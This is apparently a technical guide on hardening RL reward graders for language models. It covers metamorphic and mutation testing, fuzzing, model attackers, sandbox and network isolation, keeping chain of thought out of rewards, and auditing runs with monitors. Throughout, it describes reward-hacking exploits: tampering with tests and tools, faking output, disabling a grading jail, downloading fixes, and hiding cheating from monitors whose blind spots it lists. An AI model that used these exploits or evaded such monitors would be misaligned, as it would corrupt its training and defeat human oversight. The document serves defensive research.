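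Of 2,781 workspaces left by the model Qwen3.8-Max, 1,591 contained a program that returned identical outputs for different hidden inputs.

### Answers rewritten so that the verdict is certain

A grader can pass both tests and still accept 10,001 for 10,000, the tolerance bug described earlier. Finding that bug requires testing the grader on wrong answers that are close to the reference. *Metamorphic testing*, the method used in Xin's audit, produces these answers by rewriting the reference so that its meaning changes. It can also reveal false negatives by rewriting the reference without changing its meaning and checking whether the grader still accepts it.

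For the numeric contract given earlier and a reference of 10000, the tests could include these:

| Answer in the box | Correct verdict | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| `10000.` | Accept | Comparison before removing the full stop |
| `10,000` | Accept | Commas treated as separators |
| `20000/2` | Accept | Crash on an unreduced fraction |
| `10001` | Reject | Tolerance applied to exact integers |
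| `-10000` | Reject | Sign lost during extraction |
| `10000, 7` | Reject | Credit for listing several guesses |

Xin used 43 rewrites in 14 groups. Each new rewrite adds a test for every reference. The audit ran on five machines without GPUs, with a limit of five seconds per comparison.

The results should include a separate column for coverage. If a checker returned no verdicts for a group, Xin writes "N/A" instead of an error rate of 0%.

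A grader can be tested by changing an answer in a way that shouldn't affect its grade, then checking that the grade stays the same. For example, a reference patch should still pass after its local variables are renamed, and an LLM judge should still mark a wrong answer wrong when it opens with a confident sentence.

Metamorphic tests can't find an error in the reference, since they rely on it being correct. They also cover only the rewrites that somebody thought of.

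### Fuzzing and comparing two graders

*Fuzzing* means running a program on large numbers of generated inputs, many of them malformed. *Differential testing* means running two implementations on the same inputs and inspecting the cases where their outputs differ. Ray combined the two methods to test deliberately buggy graders for arithmetic, tool calls in the JSON data format, and small Python functions. The generated attempts included contradictory answers, duplicate keys, and programs that printed the expected result without returning it. Ray then added checks to each grader one at a time.

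| Grader | Share of wrong attempts accepted as checks were added |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | First number in the text: 83.3%; final-answer marker: 23.3%; no contradictions: 23.3%; tight numeric comparison: 0% |
| Tool calls | Required keys: 87.4%; tool name: 74.8%; argument values: 37.4%; no extra keys: 24.8%; no duplicate keys: 12.4%; exact JSON object: 0% |
| Python functions | Printed text accepted: 55%; return values only: 26%; hidden tests: 0% |

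The zeros apply only to the generated cases. Ray designed both the bugs and the attempts, so the strict graders were tested only on kinds of error that Ray had anticipated. A check's apparent value also depends on when it is added. Rejecting contradictory answers removed nothing when added after the marker check, but might have removed a lot if added before it.

Ray also replayed 100 arithmetic cases through two open-source graders. Math-Verify accepted 10 of the 60 wrong answers, all of which mentioned the right value without presenting it as the final answer. A stricter grader based on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of them, but its coverage was 76%, compared with 90% for Math-Verify. The SymPy grader accepted all 40 correct answers, so the cases it didn't cover were all wrong answers. If the correct answers had been more varied, its strictness could have led it to reject some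 of them.

A third tool, jsonschema, accepted none of 80 bad tool calls because it could not parse any of them. The replay therefore did not test its rules.

Differential testing misses a bug that both graders share. Because open-source checkers often copy code from one another, the second grader should come from an unrelated project. Someone then has to read the cases where the graders disagree, because the stricter grader can be the wrong one. Ray's experiments ran in plain Python on a local machine, so a team can repeat them after every change.

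### Models that attack the grader

A fuzzer produces only the kinds of attempt that its author programmed. A language model instructed to earn reward without doing the task can find others, as in the SWE-bench attacks described earlier. But a successful attack may be a correct solution. When Rajan withheld the reference fix from the attacker, 28 of its 91 passing "exploits" (31%) matched that fix apart from trivial differences. The attacker named one of them "minimal true fix". These matches may have occurred because a short fix can also be the shortest patch that passes, though the model could have remembered the fix from the original project.

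Each success therefore needs to be checked by running it against the reference, as in Rajan's audit. Attackers also need to be run more than once. Claude Sonnet 5.5 broke at most 29 of the 49 tasks in any single run, but 35 different tasks over three runs.

Letting the attacker read the grader helps, even if the policy will not be able to, because access to the code partly makes up for using a weaker attacker. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, alternated between a model that attacked graders and one that repaired them. They then tested the repaired graders against Claude Opus 5, a stronger model that could read them. Opus 5 succeeded in 63.1% of its attempts when the weaker attacker had been able to read the source, and in 91.2% when it had not.

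Without access to the source, Opus 5 succeeded in 69.9% of attempts before the repairs and 12.1% after. With access, it still broke 71.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts. A failed attack is evidence only about that attacker and its budget, so a later policy may succeed where it failed.

These attacks are cheap compared with training. Rajan spent $14.36 on model calls for three attacker runs and the comparisons, or about 29 cents per task. The work also took a few hours of container time. Zeng and colleagues spent an average of $1.45 to $4.42 per task, depending on the benchmark, on the full attack-and-repair process. Those figures exclude some review calls.

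### Running the repair tests

After finding an exploit, a team can ask a model to write a test that blocks it. Rajan tried this on 11 tasks. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result on the gold patch, 65 (61.9%) failed. One of these required Django's `escape` function to decode HTML characters, although the function is meant to encode them. Adding that test to the reward would penalise correct solutions.

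Running each test on the gold patch removes these errors, but the test must also fail on the exploit. Rajan had an LLM judge predict whether each test would fail on the exploit, then ran the tests to check. Of the 61 verdicts that execution could settle, 30 were wrong. Even for tests that had already passed on the gold patch, 16 of 42 verdicts were wrong because the exploit passed too. In the version without the gold-patch check, the judge reported seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

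A repair test should count only if running it shows that it passes on the reference and fails on the exploit. An error or a skipped test should count as a failure. Under this rule, Rajan obtained working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in SWE-smith's training data. If no test meets both conditions, the team can drop the task.

The script that runs these checks needs testing too. One of Rajan's scripts applied the parts of a patch that fitted, discarded the rest and ran the tests anyway. It now stops with an error if any part doesn't fit.

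The rule is cheap to apply. The repair process cost $3.60 with the check on the gold patch and $5.57 without it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference doesn't prove that the check saves money.

A repair can also make a grader reject correct solutions that differ from the reference. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) checked some repairs only against the reference solution, and one repair blocked a legitimate way of compiling GPU code that the reference did not use.

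Zeng and colleagues required three checks for each repair to a grader: a review of the change, a replay of known good solutions, and a test on a new solution written by a model that had seen neither the reference solution nor the grader. In one case, all 11 known good solutions passed, but the new one failed because the repaired grader no longer collected a file that the new solution needed. Across 102 terminal tasks, Opus 5's honest success rate was 91.2% with the three checks and 71.2% without them.

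### Mutation testing

*Mutation testing* measures how well a program's tests catch faults. A developer inserts a small fault, such as a reversed comparison, and sees whether any test fails. A team can do this to its grader by, for example, loosening the numeric tolerance a hundredfold. If every test still passes, no test checks whether the tolerance is too loose.

Mutation testing can also be applied to the grader itself, if the mutants are correct outputs damaged in known ways. Rajan scaled, shuffled or otherwise corrupted the reference outputs of 40 science tasks, producing 780 mutants without any model calls. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, though model attackers had not broken any of the five. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward when every location was NaN. Model attackers look for shortcuts, whereas mutation also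 finds loose tolerances and fields that the grader never reads.

Agent tasks need another kind of mutant, a run that does everything requested and something more. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) edited correct runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. In one task, the agent must request money from colleagues for a shared dinner. Abrich repeated the last request, so one colleague received it twice, and the grader still passed the run.

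AppWorld's graders rejected all 168 runs with missing or incorrect work, but accepted six runs with a confirmed duplicate action. Another 33 repeats passed, but Abrich did not count them as errors because they had not increased the application's count of changes. With an added check on the number of new records, the graders rejected all six duplicates and accepted the correct runs. In WorkArena, which uses business software, 36 runs that filled in an unrequested field passed when the grader ran only after submission.

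Abrich wrote the edits after reading the graders' code, so these results don't show how common the errors are. In training, the duplicate request would earn the same reward as a correct run, so the reward would neither encourage nor discourage it. An audit that looks only for unusually high scores would miss it.

Teams should measure a grader's error rates on cases they did not use to tune it. After Li and colleagues adjusted their comparison rules, their graders rejected all 28,808 damaged outputs and accepted all 7,065 harmless variations. They then froze the graders and tested them on 1,200 new cases, where the graders accepted 3 of 800 wrong outputs and rejected 6 of 400 correct ones. All six rejections involved the same 3D surface drawn with a different mesh, and the sample contained only 24 correct geometric outputs. The false-negative rate was therefore 25% for geometry, compared with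 1.5% overall.

### Short trial runs

A short training run can produce rollouts that the test authors did not anticipate. The grader being tested supplies the reward, while a stricter grader scores the same rollouts without affecting training. If the reward keeps rising while the stricter score levels off or falls, the policy is probably exploiting the grader being tested.

Holding out tasks is not enough to test a grader. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) trained a policy to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker. At the final checkpoint, the reward was 0.752 on training tasks and 0.539 on validation tasks, which suggests overfitting to the training tasks. But both figures come from the same reward, so comparing them could miss an exploit that works equally well on both sets. The reward gave partial credit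 to programs that built without being verified, and the researchers separately looked for strategies that exploited this.

A trial can easily be too short. Of the problems described earlier, the collapse into empty responses took about 170 steps to appear, and the gap on the rule-learning task took about 250. Gupta and Joshi also report training a policy against a fine-tuned judge whose scores diverged from a trusted score only near step 450. A 100-step trial might have missed all three problems.

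One trial training run may not be enough to show that a grader can be exploited. In a study where policies could overwrite the tests, only two of eight runs learned to do so with reinforcement learning alone. At that rate, there is a 75% chance that a single run won't learn to do it, and a 24% chance that none of five runs will. A short run could also miss hacking that appears later. In another study, hacking attempts failed at first and became less common, but then hacking returned and reached 99.9%.

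In Zhang's experiment with weak Python tests, the gap was large but stable, which suggests that its growth matters more than its size. A flat gap is weaker evidence if the trial uses a smaller model to save money, because the full-size model may find exploits that the smaller one can't.

### Formal verification

A test covers particular inputs, but a formal proof can cover all of them. For a small grader, someone could prove that it always finishes, never crashes, and gives reward only under stated conditions. The hard part is choosing the conditions. For the checker with the tolerance bug, this statement is true and provable:

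$$\text{accept}(a,g) \iff |a-g| \le 10^{-4}\,|g|.$$

The proof would succeed and leave the bug in place. A more useful statement to prove would be that, for all integers a and g, the grader accepts a only if a = g. That proof would fail because 10,001 and 10,000 are a counterexample. The metamorphic test with neighbouring integers finds the same counterexample with much less work.

A proof about a grader would also not cover the system around it. The reference answer might be wrong, another program might pass the grader the wrong text, or the policy might be able to change the grader's files. For a code task, a proof could show that the grader gives reward only when every test passes, but not that the tests capture what the user wanted. For an LLM judge, a correct verdict usually has no precise definition, so the judge's correctness can't be proved. Proof is most worthwhile for small components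 that many environments share, such as a number parser or the code that adds up rewards.

A team that asks a model to prove a grader correct should have a person approve the theorem and prevent the model from editing it. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training in which a program can pass verification merely by weakening its specification. The reward code therefore compares the specification with the original and ranks such a program below a partial proof that leaves the specification unchanged.

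### A release gate

A *release gate* is a set of conditions that a grader must meet before a training run uses it. The number of test cases it requires depends on the highest error rate the team will accept. If a grader makes no errors on n independent cases, its true error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 cases without an error rule out rates above about 1%.

A few errors in a test considerably widen the range of plausible error rates. Li and colleagues found 3 false positives in 800 cases, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.1%. In a separate check against human judgements, their graders accepted 2 of 100 wrong outputs, which is compatible with a rate of up to 7%.

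The cases also need to be independent. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within groups of eight rollouts, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. With that correlation, eight rollouts of one task carry about as much information as

$$\frac{8}{1 + 7 \times 0.53} \approx 1.7$$

independent ones. It is better to label one rollout from each of 300 tasks than eight from each of 38.

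The thresholds below are a proposal for a large training run, based on these calculations and the failures described so far. A low-stakes experiment could use smaller samples.

| Test | Sample | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| References | Every task, three times; 50 random tasks, 20 times | Every run passes |
| Stubs | Every task | No stub averages more than 0.05 on any task |
| Rewritten or damaged answers | 300 new correct cases and 300 new wrong ones for each type of output | No wrong answer accepted; at most 6 correct ones rejected; verdicts on at least 99% |
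| Second grader | 1,000 outputs from the starting policy, one per task | A person has read up to 100 disagreements and found no unexplained pattern |
| Model attackers | 100 tasks, three runs each, with the grader's source | At most 5 tasks broken; no exploit works on more than one |
| Human labels | 300 accepted and 300 rejected outputs, one per task | At most 3 accepted outputs wrong, with no shared trigger; at most 15 rejected outputs correct |
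| Trial run | Three runs of 500 steps | The gap between the two graders grows by less than 2 points after step 50 |

An exploit that works on several tasks should block the release even if every other figure is good. If the attackers break more than five tasks in the sample, the team should attack the whole set, because repairing only the broken tasks leaves similar faults in the rest. At Rajan's 29 cents per task, attacking 10,000 tasks would cost about $2,900.

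Labelling outputs by hand is likely to be the slowest part. At five minutes per output, 600 labels take 50 hours. The labellers should not see the grader's verdicts, and two people should label at least some of the same outputs. In Li and colleagues' check, two people working separately agreed on 192 of 200 outputs before resolving their disagreements on the other eight.

If the team repairs a grader that failed a condition, the failed cases become regression tests. They can't also show that the new version's error rate is low, so the team has to draw a fresh sample before checking the grader against the conditions again.

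## How to isolate the grader from the model

A release gate tests a grader on machines that no policy has used. During training, the grader may start on a machine where the policy has had administrator rights for hours and could have changed the files that the grader relies on. Isolation has to limit what the policy can read or change in the grader, because otherwise the policy can earn reward without doing the task. It also has to limit what the grader can read from the policy. Exposing the chain of thought to the grader, as Anthropic did by accident, can train the policy to write whatever reasoning raises its score.

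### The trust boundary

A *trust boundary* separates the parts of a system the grader can rely on from the parts the policy could have altered. In the Avalon-M1 run, agents had administrator rights in their sandbox. They couldn't set the clock or trace other processes, but they could rewrite almost any file, including the compilers, the system libraries and the program that runs the platform's commands. Zarov and colleagues therefore trusted only gVisor, the software that separates the sandbox from the host machine, and services outside the sandbox, such as the environment server and the network proxy.

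The team saw agents probe the platform in 25 environments, including 23 of 146 sessions in a hacking exercise. When agents tried to kill or tamper with the sandbox's own processes, they only ended their own sessions. The team found no case in which an agent obtained credentials.

Reference answers never enter the sandbox. The environment copies hidden tests into it only when grading starts, in a randomly named directory that it deletes afterwards. For that short period, the tests share a machine with any processes the policy left running.

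The environment server also checks from outside whether the agent has replaced a tool or an input file. It lists these files during setup and compares that list with a new one at grading time. An agent can reset a file's modification time, but the system keeps a second timestamp that the agent can't change without permission to set the clock. The server repeats the check before it blocks anything, and again after grading, before it gives credit.

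The weak point is that tools inside the sandbox produce the listing, so a model that replaced several of them together could hide the change. Zarov and colleagues have not seen this happen. They record every command in a log kept outside the sandbox, so searching the log would reveal the replacement.

### Designs that the Avalon team rejected

Several simpler designs look safer than they are. A *jail* here is a restricted space in which the grader runs the submitted program.

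| Rejected design | What it would achieve | Why the team rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Rely only on restrictions while the program runs | Limits what the program can reach | The program may already contain an interpreter or a table of answers |
| Build and grade on the environment server | Makes tampering in the sandbox irrelevant | The policy's code would run beside the references, with network access, on a machine that every session shares |
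| Check the checking tools inside the sandbox | Would reveal replaced tools | The agent could also have replaced the tools that do this check |
| Refuse to grade if the jail fails | No program runs without the jail | An agent could cancel its grade by disabling the jail |

The mandatory jail would have stopped the silent fallback that let a Python server pass as a Rust program. But if the trainer drops rollouts whose grading ends in an error, the model can avoid a penalty by making the jail fail. Cursor's Composer exploited the same loophole with invalid tool calls.

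Zarov and colleagues therefore keep the grade and record the jail's failure in the result's metadata. This means some programs run without the jail, so somebody has to monitor that record. The jail is only a second layer of defence. For tasks that require a program built from scratch, the main check happens when the grader builds it.

In Rust, the build rejects code marked `unsafe` because it could bypass the other checks. The finished program may not import functions that start other programs, and it may include only approved libraries. The build runs offline with a fixed set of tools. These rules catch a disguised interpreter before it runs, but every language needs its own version. OCaml has no setting that bans unsafe code, so the team had to write a separate check of the source and build files.

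### Network rules

Hiding references from the model can be pointless if the model has network access. In SWE-rebench V2, 11 of the 19 rollouts that earned a reward of 1.0 had fetched material from the network. Disconnecting every sandbox would be simplest, but some tasks need to download packages or models, so the Avalon team disconnected sandboxes where it could.

A rule that covers a whole host is too coarse, because the same host can serve both a needed library and the fix. The Avalon proxy applies an ordered list of rules to each request's host, path and HTTP method, the part of a request that distinguishes, for example, a download from an upload. This illustrative policy is for a task in the Go language, and the first matching rule applies:

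```
deny    any method   module proxy   the task's own module and its forks
allow   GET          module proxy   every other module
deny    any method   every host     every path
```

The order matters because Go's public module proxy also serves later versions of the task's own repository. If the general permission came first, the policy could download the fix as an ordinary package. Forks need the same treatment because they carry the same releases under other names.

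Setup often needs wider network access than the agent does. The Avalon environments switch to a stricter policy before the agent's first command and close every connection opened under the old one. The proxy refuses a disallowed request immediately and gives a reason, so that a legitimate build doesn't hang. It can also let such requests through and log them. A new policy is worth running in this mode first, because whoever lists the task's dependencies will probably miss a few.

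### Feedback and error messages

The grader's reply also crosses the boundary between grader and model, and the reference leaks described earlier usually happened this way. Error messages are the easiest part of the reply to overlook. When a comparison fails, a test framework typically prints both values, so a message like "expected 42, got 41" reveals the answer to the policy.

The grader should keep a private log, which can contain everything, and send the policy a separate record with only the fields that the contract names. An unexpected error should produce a fixed message with an identifier that engineers can look up in the log.

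This makes it harder for the policy to fix genuine formatting errors. One solution is to check the format in a separate step that has no access to the reference answer. That step can return a specific error, such as "line 3 is not valid JSON", without risk of revealing the answer.

### Grading in a separate sandbox

It is better to copy the policy's finished work to a clean sandbox and grade it there than to run the grader in the sandbox where the policy worked. Harbor (2026), a framework for running agent tasks, added this option on 15 May. The task's author lists the files to copy, and the grader's sandbox can have its own software, memory and network settings. Developers can install the grader's packages in advance, which avoids downloads that sometimes fail during grading.

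The drawback of a separate grader is that it receives only copied files. If a task is to start a web server, the grader can't inspect the running server and has to start it again. Support varies between tools. Prime Intellect's list of Harbor features missing from its verifiers library includes sandboxes without a network and the choice between shared and separate graders, so a team should check what its version supports.

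Zeng and colleagues measured how well separation works on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. They ran each task's reference solution in a disposable sandbox, noted which files changed, and used this to list the files to copy to a clean grading sandbox. They then ran the attack-and-repair process described earlier for up to 15 rounds, and its repairs could also shorten the list. The table gives the success rates of Claude Opus 5, which took no part in the repairs.

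| Version of the tasks | Cheats without help | Cheats with a list of known exploits | Cheats with the grader's source | Solves honestly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate sandbox only | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Repairs only | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| Separate sandbox and repairs | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Separating the grader from the model alone more than halved unaided cheating and didn't reduce honest success. It worked best against known exploits, because most of them replace a tool that the grader later runs on the same machine. It helped little against attackers who could read the grader, because they can target weaknesses in the checks themselves.

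These figures fit the Avalon team's view that a separate sandbox is not enough. A clean machine still has to process whatever the policy sends it. In a task to fix the astronomy library Astropy, the automatic list copied the whole project folder, so the submission could include its own versions of the tests. The repair model cut the list to the one file that needed fixing and added tests that belonged to the grader. When Zeng and colleagues kept every task's list fixed and allowed repairs only elsewhere, Opus 5's unaided success rate was 24.2%, twice the rate with the full method.

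A list that is too short rejects honest work, as in the missing-file case described earlier.

The benefit of separation depends on the kind of task. On 155 automatically generated terminal tasks from the SETA set, separation lowered Opus 5's unaided success only from 90.1% to 62.8%. Some of those graders check for superficial signs of success. One task required a working virtual display, but its grader accepted a script that printed the expected screen sizes. Wrong patches that pass weak tests, like those Rajan found, don't require tampering either, so they would also pass in a clean sandbox.

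On KernelBench, the grader has to run the submitted GPU code to time it. Zeng and colleagues therefore used a separate sandbox and also moved the timing into another process, and Opus 5's unaided success fell from 93.1% to 3.1%. Later repairs ran the submission as an unprivileged user and before the grader produced the reference outputs, so there were no answers for it to read.

The researchers had told all these attacker models to cheat. Nobody has yet trained a policy against the repaired graders to see whether it cheats less, and Zeng and colleagues leave that to future work.

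### What the grader may read

In the other direction, the main rule is to keep the chain of thought out of the reward. OpenAI uses its models' reasoning to detect reward hacking and aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on that reasoning. In one OpenAI experiment, a monitor that could read the reasoning was very successful at flagging agents that tried to subvert unit tests. As described earlier, penalising the reasoning can hide the cheating without stopping it.

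An agent's reasoning can also mislead a judge. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) rewrote the agent's reasoning in 800 recorded attempts at web tasks, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. In one case, an agent selected 31 March as a hotel check-in date instead of 30 March. When the rewritten reasoning said that the system had confirmed the right date, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its verdict from failure to success, although the error was visible in the evidence.

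Invented progress of this kind raised the false-positive rates of GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V by 20 to 30 points. Warning the judge not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the increase from 27 to 18 points for GPT-4o, and from 7.5 to 3 points for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer judges may do better, but leaving the reasoning out removes the problem whichever judge is used.

An agent's ordinary summary of its work may be less harmful. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three judges assess patches from 21 coding agents on 100 tasks, and randomly varied whether they also saw the agent's final message. Seeing the message caused no detectable rise in the acceptance of failed patches. However, the messages were not written to deceive, and the judges could compare them with the code. Training against a judge can reward a policy for writing more persuasive summaries, so the result is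 only weak support for showing summaries to a judge that produces the reward.

The safest way to enforce the rule is an *allowlist*, which names the fields that the grader receives and excludes everything else:

```
@dataclass(frozen=True)
class GraderInput:
    task_id: str
    answer: str
    files: dict[str, bytes]

def make_input(rollout, contract):
    return GraderInput(
        task_id=rollout.task_id,
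        answer=rollout.final_answer,
        files={p: rollout.files[p] for p in contract.output_paths
               if p in rollout.files})
```

The allowlist keeps a new rollout field out of the grader until someone adds it to `GraderInput`, which is a small, visible change for the rules owner to review. If the code instead deleted the reasoning and passed the rest of the rollout, any new field containing reasoning, such as a summary of earlier steps, would reach every grader by default. Python doesn't enforce type annotations at runtime, so the grader should run in a separate process that receives only the `GraderInput` object.

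A length penalty is a special case because it depends on the reasoning by design, but the reward code can pass the token count without the text. The penalty still puts some pressure on the reasoning, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) warns that training for short reasoning can discard information that a monitor needs.

An allowlist controls which fields reach the grader, but not what those fields contain. A parser may fail to find the end of the reasoning and put all of it into `final_answer`. A policy may also write reasoning in its answer or in code comments, where the reward will necessarily affect that reasoning. A person therefore still has to read some complete grader inputs.

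### Changing only the reasoning

Redwood Research proposes a test that can run automatically across many environments: take a stored rollout, change only its chain of thought, and see whether the reward changes. A practical version has four steps:

1. Choose several rollouts from every environment and every kind of episode within it. A purely random sample could miss a fault like the smaller one in Claude Opus 4.6, which affected only requests for a certain kind of report.
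2. Make copies with the reasoning deleted, exchanged for another rollout's, or extended with an admission of cheating.
3. Run the complete reward code on the originals and the copies. Calling the grader directly would skip the code that prepares its input.
4. Compare the exact inputs that each grader received, and then the scores.

Comparing the grader's inputs takes almost no compute and involves no noise. If two transcripts differ only in their reasoning, the inputs should be identical, byte for byte. The scores are still worth comparing because a grader might use the task number to fetch the full transcript from a database, and comparing inputs wouldn't reveal this. For a test suite or an answer checker, any change in the score is a failure.

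An LLM judge can give different scores to the same input. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran an unchanged judge and found that the overall score moved by about a point while 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. If a team alters the reasoning and 22% of verdicts change, that alone would be almost no evidence of a leak. The team also has to score unchanged copies and compare the two rates. It should mix the two sets of requests so that a change in the judge's service affects both equally.

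Lowering the judge's *temperature*, which controls the randomness of its output, reduces noise but doesn't always remove it. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), agreement between repeated scores at temperature 0 was 0.998 for Claude Opus 4.6 but 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro, where 1 is perfect agreement.

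For numerical scores, let A and A′ be two scores of the unchanged rollout and B the score after the change. The noise is the same in both comparisons, so subtracting one variance from the other leaves the effect of the reasoning:

$$s^2 = \mathrm{Var}(B-A) - \mathrm{Var}(A'-A).$$

Suppose a judge scores from 0 to 10, and repeated scores of one input have a standard deviation of 1 point. Then Var(A′ − A) is 2. If Var(B − A) is 2.5, s² is 0.5, so the reasoning typically moves a score by about 0.7 points. (A shift that is equal for every rollout doesn't appear in s, but GRPO would subtract it anyway.)

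With 1,000 rollouts and one score for each of A, A′ and B, noise would hide an effect smaller than about half a point. Averaging ten scores for each lowers that limit to about 0.15 points but takes 30,000 judge calls instead of 3,000. Repetition doesn't correct a judge's bias. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, concludes that it "sharpens a biased estimate". That is a drawback for grading but not here, because the team is looking for a consistent bias towards certain reasoning.

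A check that finds no problem in typical rollouts can still miss a rare effect. OpenAI built a system to detect graders that read the chain of thought and found some in its earlier training runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of rollouts. OpenAI found no easily measurable effect on the rewards or on how well monitors could use the model's reasoning.

Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis but describes a case that the evidence wouldn't rule out. If the policy mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected rollouts, and the grader lowered the reward only there, the penalty would apply to about 15 rollouts in a million. That is too few to change an average, but training could still teach the policy to stop mentioning the goal. Inserting such admissions, as in step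 2, tests for this case without waiting for them to occur.

Redwood Research also suggests reporting the reasoning's effect as a percentage of the reward's standard deviation during training. In the example, if the standard deviation is 2.5 points, an effect of 0.7 points is 28%, which is too large to ignore.

Passing the test rules out only a direct route from the reasoning to the reward. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes how penalising a statement in a model's answers can also make it rarer in the reasoning, partly because the same weights produce both. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) adds that if human raters see the reasoning, their preferences can influence a reward model that never receives it as input. An allowlist can't block these indirect routes, so a team that relies on monitoring also has to keep measuring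 whether its monitors work. OpenAI plans to publish such measurements with each new frontier reasoning model.

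## How to audit a training run and repair what it finds

Some reward bugs get past review, testing and isolation, and others stay harmless until the policy is good enough to trigger them. A team therefore has to keep checking the reward during training. Zarov and colleagues audited the Avalon-M1 run every one to three days. Each audit covered 10,000 to 100,000 sessions in 147 environments, or about 70 to 700 per environment on average.

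### What an audit round checks

A round began with a record of each session: the text, reward and metadata of every tool result, every error, and the reason the session ended. The team then ran four kinds of check on these records. This sketch shows them for one environment:

```
def audit(sessions):
    broken = [s for s in sessions if s.final_results > 1
              or s.results_after_end or not isfinite(s.reward)]
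    lost = mean(s.ended_by_exception for s in sessions)
    leads = [s for s in sessions if matches(SIGNATURES, s.commands, s.outputs)]
    scored = [s for s in sessions if isfinite(s.reward)]
    cluster = Counter(s.reward for s in scored).most_common(1)
    best = sorted(scored, key=lambda s: s.reward)[-3:]
    return broken, lost, leads, cluster, best
```

The first list contains violations of run-wide *invariants*, rules that every session should obey whatever its task, so a single violation proves that there is a bug. Each session should have one final result, the environment should accept nothing after that result, and the reward should be a finite number.

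The second value is a health rate, the share of sessions that ended early because of an exception in the environment or infrastructure. These failures can bias training, as the sandbox crashes did when they were scored as 0.

The third check searches commands and outputs for *signatures*, text patterns that often accompany cheating. Zarov and colleagues looked for reads of the grader's files, version-control commands that reached past the task's starting point, downloads from code-hosting sites, and scripts that went through the environment's test programs. They also searched the feedback to the policy for text that resembled the reference. A match is only a reason to investigate, since an honest agent may also download a library.

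The last check is for many sessions with exactly the same score, which usually mean that a constant answer earns reward, as with the 53 WebAssembly sessions that printed "error" every time. This works only for graded scores, because in an all-or-nothing environment every session scores 0 or 1. The team also rebuilt the work of each environment's three highest-scoring sessions from the history of writes and edits, then inspected it. This meant inspecting up to 441 submissions per round, but the team didn't have to know in advance what a hack would look like.

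The interval between audit rounds should depend more on training steps than on days. In a study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers gave each judge one of eight biases and trained policies against the judges. The policies exploited six of the biases, the first after 68 steps and the last after 478. A fast run could pass 68 steps overnight.

### How many inputs to read

Some faults leave no signature in the rollout, so somebody has to read what the reward code received. If a fault affects a share f of episodes, a random sample of n contains at least one case with probability

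$$P = 1-(1-f)^n.$$

| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 inputs include a case | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1% | 63% | 299 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

The first and last rows correspond to Anthropic's two exposures of the chain of thought, though the smaller one affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes. The table's figures hold only if the reader recognises the fault in every affected input. A reader who misses half the cases effectively halves f, but still has a 98% chance of catching the larger fault in 100 inputs.

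*Stratifying* the sample means dividing the episodes into groups and drawing some from each. Suppose 147 environments each supply the same number of episodes, and one of them always passes the reasoning to its grader. A random sample of 147 inputs would have a 63% chance of including a case, while a sample of one input from each environment would always include one. Stratifying helps more when the faulty environment is rarely used. If it supplies 0.01% of the episodes, a random sample needs about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including a case, but a stratified sample still needs only one input from that environment.

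Stratifying by environment helps much less if the fault affects only some of an environment's episodes. If the faulty environment exposes the reasoning in a tenth of its episodes, a 95% chance of finding the fault requires 29 inputs from each environment, or 4,263 in total. A random sample would need about 4,400. The groups should match the way faults arise. Grouping by environment suits Anthropic's larger exposure, while grouping by type of request and stage of the run suits the smaller one. Redwood Research suggests paying special attention to the end of training, when a few episodes may have more influence on the model.

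A stratified sample overrepresents small environments, so the team has to weight the results when it estimates an overall rate:

$$\hat f = \sum_h w_h \hat f_h,$$

where w_h is the share of all episodes that belong to group h and f̂_h the share of that group's sample with the fault.

If a team can describe a fault as a text pattern, it doesn't need to sample. For example, a program can search every grader input for the marker that opens the reasoning. Reading a sample is useful for finding faults that nobody has described yet.

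### Monitors that read every rollout

A language model can read far more rollouts than people can, and it can look for cheating in general instead of listed patterns. In the test mentioned earlier, a key component of Anthropic's training monitor flagged about 90% of realistic reward hacks often enough for them to count as severe. This is a percentage of hacks, not of individual rollouts. The monitor also reliably detected several published datasets known to make models misaligned.

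It missed four kinds of hack:

- trying to use a tool in an unsupported way, which the monitor classified as inefficient tool use;
- doing only the part of the task that would be graded, or picking out tasks that offered "free points";
- stating a wrong answer so confidently that a grader model accepted it;
- a hack that the training prompt had described as permissible.

The last one is the easiest to fix. The monitor should report a hack even if the prompt permits it, because the hack still reveals a fault in the reward. The second and third are harder because each action looks normal, and the monitor would need information about what the user wanted or what the right answer was. The 90% figure also comes from hacks Anthropic already knew about, so it probably overstates how well the monitor does on new ones.

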